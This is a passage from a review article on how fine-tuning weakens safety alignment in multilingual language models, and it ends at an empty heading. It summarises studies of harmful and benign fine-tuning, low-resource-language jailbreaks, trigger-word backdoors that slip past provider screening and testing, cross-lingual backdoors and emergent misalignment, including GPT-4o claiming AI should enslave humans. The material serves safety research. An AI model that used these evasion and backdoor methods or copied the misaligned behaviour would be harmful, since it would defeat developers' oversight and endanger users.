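# How fine-tuning erodes safety in multilingual language models

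## What is safety alignment, and how can further training undo it?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), based on the text so far, and picking one. Companies that turn these models into assistants train them to decline harmful requests, such as for help with fraud, while still answering ordinary ones. This training is called safety alignment. Developers often train the finished model further on a smaller dataset to improve it at a particular task or in a particular language, which is called fine-tuning. Researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can remove much of a model's safety alignment, sometimes with data that contain nothing harmful. Others showed the same year that the alignment was weaker in some languages even before fine-tuning. Since most large models now handle dozens of languages,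 a developer who fine-tunes one in Italian may also change how it responds to harmful requests in Bengali.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. It gains its knowledge at this stage, including dangerous knowledge, but doesn't learn to refuse requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that predicting text is a different goal from being helpful and harmless. Developers usually use two further kinds of training to make the model helpful and harmless. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers, and for a harmful request the good answer is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, a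 second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well. Companies then pay testers to get around the safeguards (red-teaming) and fix the weaknesses they find.

A refusal is text the model generates, like any other answer. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) quotes GPT-4's stock refusal, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that". Safety alignment adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, so that the opening words of a refusal become very likely when a request is harmful. If the alignment reaches too far, the model also refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A provider may put filters around the model, but the model itself has no separate mechanism for refusing, so any later training that changes the weights can also change how likely it is to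 refuse.

### What fine-tuning changes

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects prompts, writes the response that the model ought to give to each, and trains on the pairs. The sample data in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide for customers of its cloud service, teach a chatbot to answer factual questions correctly but sarcastically. For each pair the training software computes a loss:

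loss = −log p(response | prompt)

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives to the whole response. That probability is a product over tokens, so the loss is a sum over tokens. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.1. Training repeatedly shifts the weights a little in whatever direction lowers the total. Qi and colleagues write the whole procedure as a search for a change Δθ to the aligned weights θ:

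minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

In this formula, aᵢ is the desired answer in example i, uᵢ is the user's message, and sᵢ is the system prompt, a standing instruction the developer places before the conversation.

The fine-tuning loss covers only the examples in the dataset, so it would not change if the model stopped refusing requests outside it. Those refusals survive only if the changes to the weights happen not to affect them. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples in which the assistant carries out harmful requests, so the loss falls as refusals become less likely. Doing this on purpose is called a fine-tuning attack. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content for an ordinary purpose, so any effect on safety is a side effect.

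Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is much cheaper. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original count. B starts at zero, so the model begins training with its behaviour unchanged. The product BA is a full-sized matrix and can alter every entry of W₀, but only through combinations of 16 independent directions. Microsoft uses LoRA in its service. Google Cloud offers customers both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing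 less data, and full fine-tuning as having higher potential quality. The small number of trained weights is no assurance of safety, because it is enough to teach a model a new task, and removing the model's tendency to refuse may take even fewer.

### Why languages start out unequal

A multilingual model learns its languages mainly from pre-training text, which is unevenly distributed among them. English makes up roughly two fifths of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most developers use, and thousands of languages barely appear in it. Safety training is even more uneven. According to Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, models acquire multilingual ability in pre-training that later safety training, mostly in English, does not properly regulate. This is most worrying for languages in which a model can give useful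 help but has seen few or no refusals.

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, whatever its number of speakers. Bengali has some 285 million native speakers and still counts as low-resource by one common measure. Researchers mostly use one of two gradings:

- Pratik Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*, sorted nearly 2,500 languages into classes from 0 to 5. They looked at how much plain text exists in each language and how much labelled data, meaning text that people have annotated for some task. Languages in class 0, by far the largest class, have almost nothing of either kind. Class 5 has seven members, among them English, Spanish and Chinese.
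- Deng and colleagues go by a language's share of Common Crawl. Above 1% it is high-resource, from 0.1% to 1% medium-resource, and below 0.1% low-resource.

The gradings do not always agree. Yong and colleagues, who follow Joshi's data, put Arabic among the high-resource languages and Bengali in the middle. Grading by share of Common Crawl puts Arabic in the middle and Bengali at the bottom. Both are proxies for how much of each language went into a given model, which developers seldom publish. A claim about "low-resource languages" therefore means little unless the reader knows which languages the researchers tested.

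### Three situations in which safety is lost

A deliberate attacker with open weights has the most freedom. Anyone can download an open model, train it on any data with any method, and run the result privately. No provider screens the dataset or checks the trained model, and nobody can recall the weights after release.

A customer of a provider's fine-tuning service has less control. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider runs the training, and the customer can use the new model but never gets its weights. In principle the provider can inspect the data beforehand and test the model afterwards. Qi and colleagues tried to defeat both checks at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of their 100 harmful requests and 21 of the 100 harmful answers, and the screening built into the fine-tuning service stopped none of them. GPT-4, used as a grader, flagged all 100,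 so better screening was possible. But it did not flag another dataset of just ten examples, which contained nothing harmful and still broke the model's refusals. To get past testing, the researchers added three trigger words to each harmful request in the training data and mixed in 100 harmful requests without the trigger words, paired with refusals. A provider who tested the resulting model only on plain requests would have seen little wrong, because it gave answers of the most harmful grade to just 4.2% of them, compared with 63.3% when the trigger words were added to the same requests.

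Well-meaning developers are the hardest to warn because they are not looking for damage. Qi and colleagues imagine someone who builds a tutoring chatbot for high-school students, trusts the model's original alignment and never retests it. The chatbot may teach well but still give harmful answers unrelated to school. Developers who work in neglected languages have particular reason to fine-tune. Google Cloud recommends fine-tuning especially when the language or content differs a lot from the original training data.

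Access to fine-tuning varies by provider and has been changing in 2026. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. In July it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will accept no new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, though existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Google has expanded access. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, and Google Cloud also has reinforcement learning fine-tuning of Gemini models in preview. As of May 2026, Microsoft let customers fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, as well as open models such as Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b. Fine-tuning of GPT-5 was in private preview.

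Customers can still fine-tune proprietary models, though mostly not the newest ones. No company can stop people from fine-tuning a model whose weights are public. Open models are also the easiest for researchers to study, and most of the multilingual evidence comes from open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Two findings from 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's open model with 7 billion parameters. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers graded 5. It is one version of the unsafe-answer rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers unsafely. The rates before and after fine-tuning are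 listed below, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (benign), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

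The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The researchers used each dataset's prompt both before and after training, so the prompt alone cannot explain the rise.

Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI. For Llama, it took five updates of the weights. Microsoft tells its customers that ten examples, the minimum it accepts, are too few to change a model's responses noticeably. That may be sound advice for someone teaching a task, but ten harmful examples noticeably weakened refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues conclude that alignment in this period changed the models only fairly superficially, given how much work had gone into it and how little training undid it.

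In the "obedient agent" examples, which are the ones that passed GPT-4's screening, the assistant takes on a new name, declares itself absolutely obedient, and carries out innocent tasks after an eager opening phrase. Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with answers, did far less damage than the attacks. Still, nearly a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the worst grade after one pass through Alpaca. In further runs with Alpaca on Llama, higher learning rates (larger steps per update) and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. After benign fine-tuning, the categories where safety was consistently weaker included malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

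All of this work was in English. The other 2023 finding concerned models without further fine-tuning. Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, into twelve languages and gave the results to GPT-4. Human annotators marked each reply as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani.

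The figure most often quoted from this work is an attack success rate of 79%, where an attack counts as successful if it works in any one of the four low-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, compares this with a rate of under 15% for high-resource languages, but that second rate is for individual languages. Counted in the same way as the 79%, the rate is 11% for the four high-resource languages and 22% for the four mid-resource languages. The gap is wide by either method, but it does not simply grow as a language gets rarer, because a model that barely knows a language is of little use to an attacker who writes in it. About two thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 merely identified the language or translated the request.

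Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate their prompts instead of using machine translation. Their test set, MultiJail, holds 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, three each from the high-, medium- and low-resource groups. GPT-4 judged the answers after translation back into English, though automatic judges make mistakes. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 0.6% in English and averaged 4.3% in the high-resource languages, 11.3% in the medium and 14.9% in the low. GPT-4's rates were 1.0%, 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. When the researchers put a known English jailbreak (a text designed to make a model break its rules) before each prompt, ChatGPT's rate rose to 72% in English and averaged 81% in the other languages, with little difference between resource levels.

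These numbers for GPT-4 are much lower than Yong's, and the choice of languages seems to explain a good part of the difference. Both teams tested Bengali on the same version of the model and got similar results, 12.7% and 13.3%, despite using different prompts, translations and judges.

### Other test sets, and the years since

Studies in this area repeatedly use three collections of prompts besides MultiJail. Aya Red-teaming, from researchers at Cohere, contains harmful prompts written by speakers of eight languages. Each prompt has a label for whether the harm is understood everywhere or depends on local culture. SORRY-Bench has about 450 harmful requests spread evenly over about 45 kinds of harm. XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a process on a computer, and includes 200 harmful prompts for contrast.

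The models of 2023 are out of date, and their exact rates are poor evidence about current models, but the language gap has lasted. Lemofouet and colleagues find it across the literature up to 2026 and attribute it partly to uneven pre-training and a shortage of human preference data in the languages concerned. They also report a study that combines the two lines of work, in which Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned aligned models on new and even invented languages, using only benign data, and the alignment still weakened. The language of the new data (the fine-tuning language) may differ from the language in which researchers then test for safety (the evaluation language).

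## Does harmful fine-tuning in one language remove safety in others?

In the most direct test, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open models on harmful examples in one language and found both far less safe in all nine languages tested (*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*). Research on the related problems of backdoors and emergent misalignment also shows bad behaviour spreading from one language to others, though less evenly.

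### One hundred examples in a single language

Poppi and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which already refused harmful requests. They randomly drew 100 harmful requests with compliant answers from BeaverTails, a public English dataset, and machine-translated the pairs into Italian, French, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Russian, Arabic and Tagalog. Each attack fine-tuned a model on the pairs in one language. The researchers gave the models harmful prompts from MultiJail and Aya Red-teaming before and after fine-tuning.

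Their version of the unsafe-answer rate, the "violation rate", relies on two automatic judges. One is Llama Guard 3, a guard (a classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe). The other is Llama-3.1-405B, a large general-purpose model. An answer counts as harmful only if both judges label it harmful. If D₁(i) and D₂(i) are their verdicts on the answer to prompt i, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, then for N prompts:

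violation rate = (1/N) Σᵢ min(D₁(i), D₂(i))

The rate can therefore never be higher than it would be with either judge alone. This rule reduces false alarms but misses any harmful answer that only one judge flags. It does not help when both judges make the same mistake, which may well happen because both come from Meta's Llama family.

These are the violation rates before and after training on the English examples alone:

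| Evaluation language | Qwen-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% → 50.8% | 1.3% → 60.0% |
| Italian | 6.1% → 50.2% | 1.0% → 58.4% |
| Chinese | 0.0% → 48.6% | 0.0% → 59.7% |
| Bengali | 9.0% → 40.0% | 9.5% → 57.4% |
| Arabic | 3.4% → 42.5% | 0.3% → 55.2% |

Llama-3.1 lost nearly as much safety in the four languages it had not been fine-tuned on as in English. MultiJail has 315 prompts per language, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of five or six points, and the differences between Llama's final rates could be due to chance. Qwen-2's rate is almost 11 points lower in Bengali than in English, which is harder to attribute to chance.

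Bengali was the least safe of the five languages in both models before the attack, but afterwards it was no worse than English in either. In Llama-3.1, the attack narrowed the gap between the languages' highest and lowest rates from 9.5 points to 4.8. In Qwen-2, the gap widened slightly, from 9.0 points to 10.8, and English went from tied for safest to least safe.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples in any one of the other languages also raised the violation rate across the rest. Sometimes another language was affected more than the one used for fine-tuning. After training on Chinese examples, for instance, Qwen-2 was less safe in English than in Chinese. Poppi and colleagues suggest that the model may have kept more of its original restraint in Chinese, or that the judges may be better at spotting harm in some languages than in others. They attribute the spread to weights that matter for safety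 in several languages, though freezing those weights did not stop the attack.

These rates are lower than the 80% that Qi and colleagues measured in Llama-2 after training on 100 harmful examples. The two studies used different prompts, judges and amounts of training, so the lower rates do not show that newer models are more robust.

The experiment has limits. Every version of the training data is a machine translation of the same 100 English examples, so the experiment cannot show whether harmful text written by native speakers would spread in the same way. Each test prompt is in a single language, but many people mix languages within a sentence, which Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* addresses. The sample is also small, with only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

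### Did the models keep their abilities?

A model that answers every request is of little use to an attacker if the training has also ruined its knowledge or its command of the language. Poppi and colleagues conclude that an attack in one language can undo alignment in many "without hurting its original multilingual capability". Their evidence is a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school, university and professional subjects. Qwen-2's scores, as percentages of correct answers, were:

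| Exam language | Before | After English examples | After Italian examples | After Chinese examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| Italian | 64.5 | 60.9 | 60.6 | 60.9 |
| Chinese | 61.7 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| Bengali | 50.5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| Arabic | 54.2 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 51.3 |

The claim holds for Llama-3.1, whose score moved by no more than 3 points in each of the five languages tested. It also holds for Qwen-2 in English and Chinese, where scores rose slightly. Qwen-2 lost 3 to 4 points in Italian and Arabic. The claim fails for Qwen-2 in Bengali. Guessing would score about 25% on the four-option exam, and the model's margin over guessing shrank by a third, from 25.5 points to 17. Qwen-2's average over the five languages fell by only about 2 points, which obscures the larger loss in Bengali.

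The cause is unclear. The Bengali score fell by almost the same amount whether the harmful examples were in English, Italian or Chinese, so their language does not explain the loss. Any further training of this kind may damage the language the model knows least well. The researchers may also have tested the original model under slightly different conditions, since three separate training runs rarely produce such similar scores. An exam score for Qwen-2 after the same amount of harmless training would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison includes only harmfully trained models.

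Bengali had both the largest fall in exam score and the smallest rise in violation rate. If Qwen-2 had become worse at writing Bengali, some of its answers may have been too garbled for the judges to recognise as harmful, even though it no longer refused. The 40.0% could then understate how many refusals disappeared. The exam doesn't show whether this happened, because it is multiple choice and doesn't test writing.

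### Backdoors that cross languages

*TuBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, April 2024) had already shown that a backdoor planted in one language can work in others. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants through the training data, so that the model misbehaves only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Qi and colleagues used English trigger words of this kind to get past testing.

He et al. altered some of the instruction-tuning data for one or two languages so that a trigger would set off a planted behaviour, and left the data for the other languages clean. They then tested whether the trigger also worked when translated into those other languages. They tried three behaviours: producing a hateful sentence, refusing reasonable requests, and inserting a brand name into answers. Across various set-ups, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in more than seven of the twelve languages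 tested. On GPT-4o, its success rate averaged 99% across 26 languages.

However, the spread was uneven and depended on which language the attacker had altered and on the planted behaviour. In some set-ups, several languages were largely unaffected even when the attacker had altered two. Planted refusals also spread less well when the model had to write them in the user's language than when it could write them in English. Triggering a behaviour and expressing it in a new language seem to be separate problems.

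Most of this work used the pre-trained version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. It had no safety alignment to lose, so the success rates measure how well a new behaviour spreads, not how many refusals disappear. One of the planted behaviours was itself a kind of refusal, which suggests that the spread between languages is a general effect of fine-tuning, not specific to the loss of safety.

Poppi and colleagues cite the study as contemporary with their own and draw a similar distinction, arguing that harmful requests paired with compliant answers are closer to real misuse than responses made up for a backdoor. They describe their work as the first to show fine-tuning attacks generalising across languages, which is fair only if backdoors count as a separate problem. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) credits He and colleagues with the first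 systematic check that backdoors planted this way cross languages. It also reports that existing methods for cleaning prompts or removing backdoors had limited success against them.

The finding matters for anyone who collects training data from the public. He et al. note that developers build their data filters mainly for languages with plenty of text, and that data in other languages are noisier and less closely checked. An attacker could therefore slip altered examples into the data for a language that few people check and affect users of languages whose data the developer had checked carefully.

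### Emergent misalignment in eight languages

In both of those studies, the researchers trained the model towards the behaviour they then looked for. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studies a less expected effect, emergent misalignment, which it defines as fine-tuning on a narrow dataset leading to misaligned behaviour in unrelated contexts. The first known case was GPT-4o, which researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code. In conversations unrelated to code, it asserted that AI should enslave humans and gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions.

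Turner and colleagues later produced the effect with ordinary text in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on innocent questions paired with harmful answers from one narrow field, such as bad medical advice. These models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 67% in the earlier work on insecure code. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

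Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking the model open questions outside the training topic and having another model score the answers. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, count an answer as emergent misalignment if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence, which excludes nonsense. Three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on bad advice in a different field, gave such answers 27% to 35% of the time on questions outside that field.

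In *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Joana da Matta and colleagues studied Tiny Aya, an open model from Cohere Labs with 3.35 billion parameters. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) built the model to serve 70 languages and reported in *Tiny Aya* that on average 91.1% of its answers to MultiJail were safe. Da Matta and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful English text and tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, but to different degrees.

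The researchers also looked inside the model for a misalignment direction. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Haseeb and Tahir find such a direction by taking pairs of answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one aligned, and averaging the difference in activations over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ(misaligned) − hᵢ(aligned))

Here hᵢ is the average activation at one layer over all the tokens of an answer. If v captures something about misalignment, adding it to the activations should make bad answers more common. In one of Haseeb and Tahir's models, adding v raised the number of bad answers from 30 to 48 out of 80. They warn that v may also reflect differences in content or style between the two sets of answers.

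Tiny Aya appeared to have one such direction shared across languages. Misalignment spread more strongly to languages whose internal representations overlapped more with it. This fits the idea that the model controls part of its behaviour through representations common to many languages, so that a change made through English affects each other language in proportion to how much it shares them. But the correlation rests on only eight languages, and a third factor could produce it. Models are much better at some languages than others, and that could affect both the overlap and the chance that a misaligned answer is coherent enough to count.

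The abstract gives no rates, so the gap between the most and least affected languages could be a few points or tens of points. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) notes that the strength of transfer "varied significantly across language pairs" and that the team would soon make the work public. Comparing Hindi, Urdu and Marathi in the full results could help show how much of the transfer depends on script. Hindi and Urdu are very close when spoken but use different scripts, while Hindi and Marathi share a script.

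Rates of emergent misalignment are hard to interpret even in English. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models after training on 13 datasets. They argue that the usual rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds, and can reflect lost ability rather than misalignment. This is a particular risk in Hausa or Yoruba, where a small model may give poor advice simply because it struggles with the language. Models with similar overall rates also misbehaved in different ways, so equal rates in two languages would not prove that the same thing had gone wrong in both.

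Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also found that internal signs that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment did not reliably match the model's behaviour. Those signs differ from the direction in Tiny Aya, so this result does not refute da Matta and colleagues, but it is a reason to check how often the model misbehaves in each language before relying on the internal evidence.

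### What spreads, and who would notice

All three studies changed a model using data in one or two languages and found that its behaviour also changed in languages they had not targeted. The behaviour that spread differed between studies. Poppi and colleagues' models gave harmful answers when asked for them. A backdoored model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. Emergent misalignment can put people at risk even when they ask ordinary questions, so a test made up only of harmful requests could miss it.

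Retesting either of Poppi and colleagues' English-trained models in English would have revealed the damage. A model with a backdoor would pass the same test in any language if the developer did not know the trigger. Checking the training data is no easier, since a filter that works only in English would miss harmful examples in Bengali. Poppi and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter harmful data in every language before fine-tuning.

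The spread was also more even in their experiment than in the other two. One plausible reason is that a model that stops refusing only needs abilities it already has in each language, whereas a model with a backdoor has to recognise a trigger and produce a particular response. The choice of languages may also matter, since Da Matta and colleagues included Hausa and Yoruba, which have far less text online than any language Poppi and colleagues tested. Nobody has yet run the different kinds of training on the same model and languages to separate the two explanations.

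Da Matta and colleagues trained only in English, so their results do not show whether misalignment learned in Yoruba would reach English. Evidence on large models is also limited, because GPT-4o is the only large commercial model in these three studies and was tested only for backdoors. More powerful models were more susceptible to cross-language backdoors in the study by He and colleagues, which gives no reason to expect that scale alone would stop harm from spreading between languages.

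## Can harmless fine-tuning weaken safety, and does the language matter?

Harmless fine-tuning can do large damage to safety in one language while a test in another detects none. Qi and colleagues had measured this damage only in English. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) compared nine fine-tuning languages in six small models. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) then examined a single model more closely. The direction of the change is less predictable than after harmful fine-tuning, because some models complied with fewer harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning.

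### One thousand harmless examples in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 English prompts with responses, modelled on the Dolly collection, and checked by hand that none touched on safety. Gemini then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Every version has the same content, so differences between the models fine-tuned on them should come from the language or the quality of the translation.

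The researchers fine-tuned two sizes each of Google's Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Meta's Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). They trained each of the six models with LoRA in each of the nine languages, for both one and three epochs, and with three random seeds, which control random choices such as the order of the training examples. This produced 6 × 9 × 2 × 3 = 324 fine-tuned models. They also evaluated 27 models fine-tuned in a milder setting and the six originals, for a total of 357.

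The repeated seeds matter because safety results can vary between nearly identical fine-tuning runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained larger models on harmless English data. Between runs that differed only in their seed, the rate of compliance with harmful requests differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26.

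Hawkins and colleagues tested every model in English and in its fine-tuning language, using a 440-request version of the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench. The benchmark's classifier labels whether each answer carries out the request, and the "compliance rate" is the share of requests the model fulfils. Native speakers reviewed all the translated prompts and rewrote the faulty ones. Because the classifier works in English, a translation model first converted the non-English answers to English.

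These are the compliance rates of the three smallest models, before and after one epoch, for the three fine-tuning languages with published figures:

| Model | Fine-tuning language | Tested in English | Tested in the fine-tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same test |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
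| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same test |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | same test |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Gemma-3-1B lost the most safety. Its compliance rose sharply in both tests after training in any language except Irish. After Hindi training, Llama-3.2-1B's compliance rose 16 points on the English requests and fell 9 points on the Hindi ones. A developer who tested the model only in Hindi would have concluded that the training had made it safer.

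The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters changed less than the smaller models, and not always in the same direction. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B in English barely changed its English score, and fine-tuning it in other languages mostly lowered that score. Yet the version fine-tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as the original, which an English test would have missed. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B in any of the languages raised its compliance in English, but compliance in the fine-tuning language itself rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.

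Hawkins and colleagues conclude that training in a language other than English usually amplifies the change in safety. In about two thirds of cases, compliance in the fine-tuning language grew by a larger factor than English compliance did after English training. But the same increase in points gives a larger factor when compliance starts lower, and most of the other languages started lower than English. Gemma-3-1B's compliance grew 2.5-fold in Hindi after Hindi training and 2.2-fold in English after English training, but the increase was 25 points in Hindi and 35 in English. Better fluency may also explain some of the growth. A model that writes poor Portuguese will fail to carry out some harmful requests, and Portuguese training could improve its writing without making it less likely to refuse.

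Another limitation is that the main experiment tested each model only in English and in its own fine-tuning language. Comparing the English-trained Gemma in English with the Hindi-trained Gemma in Hindi changes both the fine-tuning language and the test language, so it cannot show which of them matters.

### Did the models become less safe, or just more or less able?

Compliance could rise because a model had become better at following instructions of any kind, or fall because the training had broken it. Hawkins and colleagues checked for these effects in three ways. They gave the models TinyMMLU, a short version of the MMLU exam. They ran the SORRY-Bench classifier on answers to harmless prompts to see whether the models had become more or less compliant in general. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting a sample of real text.

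The relation between safety and ability differed across the models. Higher exam scores went with higher compliance with harmful requests in Gemma-3-1B and, more weakly, in Llama-3.2-3B. Llama-3.2-1B became more compliant as its exam scores fell. In the remaining three models, compliance generally fall while exam scores held steady or rose. The researchers conclude that safety drift is largely independent of general ability. The best support comes from Gemma-3-1B, whose compliance with harmful requests often doubled while its compliance with harmless ones hardly changed, so it had not simply become more willing to answer everything. However, the exam is in English, so it is a poor measure of ability in Hindi or Greek.

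The result for Qwen3-0.6B is doubtful because the model also complied less with harmless prompts after fine-tuning, and the researchers suspect general degradation. Its 4.8% compliance rate in Hindi may therefore reflect a lost ability to write useful answers rather than learned restraint. Its exam scores and English perplexity did not show the same decline, but neither measure tests whether the model can answer a request usefully. Results from longer training add to the suspicion, since compliance often fell to zero in the models tested after five epochs, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to a collapse in ability.

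*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports direct evidence of a similar breakdown. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of one such model's single-letter answers unsafe, so the degradation looked like lost safety. In Qwen3-0.6B, degradation may have looked like improved safety. But unsafe answers can also become less common in a model that still works. In the same study, training Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems raised its accuracy on them from 57.7% to 72.8%, while the share of its answers that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

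Hawkins and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from training too aggressively. LoRA multiplies its correction BA by a scaling factor, α/r, where r is the rank and α is a number the developer chooses. The main runs used α/r = 8, and the milder ones used 2. In the milder runs, Gemma-3-1B's English compliance still rose from 30.2% to 44.1% after English training, 36.8% after Portuguese and 44.8% after Hindi, so the damage was not limited to the aggressive setting. The order of the languages was less stable, with Portuguese training doing more damage than English training in the main runs but less in the milder ones.

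The researchers write that all the models drifted significantly in the milder setting, which overstates the result for Llama-3.2-1B. Its English compliance rose only from 34.5% to 35.0% after English training. After Hindi training, its Hindi compliance rose slightly, from 23.0% to 25.3%, although it had fallen to 13.7% in the main setting.

More training did not reliably weaken safety further. Training for three epochs instead of one seldom changed English compliance much. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two epochs and then less common, for reasons they could not identify. Qi and colleagues had seen no steady increase with more epochs on Alpaca either, and suggested that an overfitted model is also worse at answering harmful requests.

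Translation quality explains part of the Irish results but showed no clear relation to safety in the other languages. Native speakers reviewed a tenth of each training set and judged 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. Hawkins and colleagues also checked whether safety correlated with how well resourced each language is. They found a significant correlation only in two of the smallest models, and only when they tested in the fine-tuning language.

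### Larger internal changes did not mean larger losses of safety

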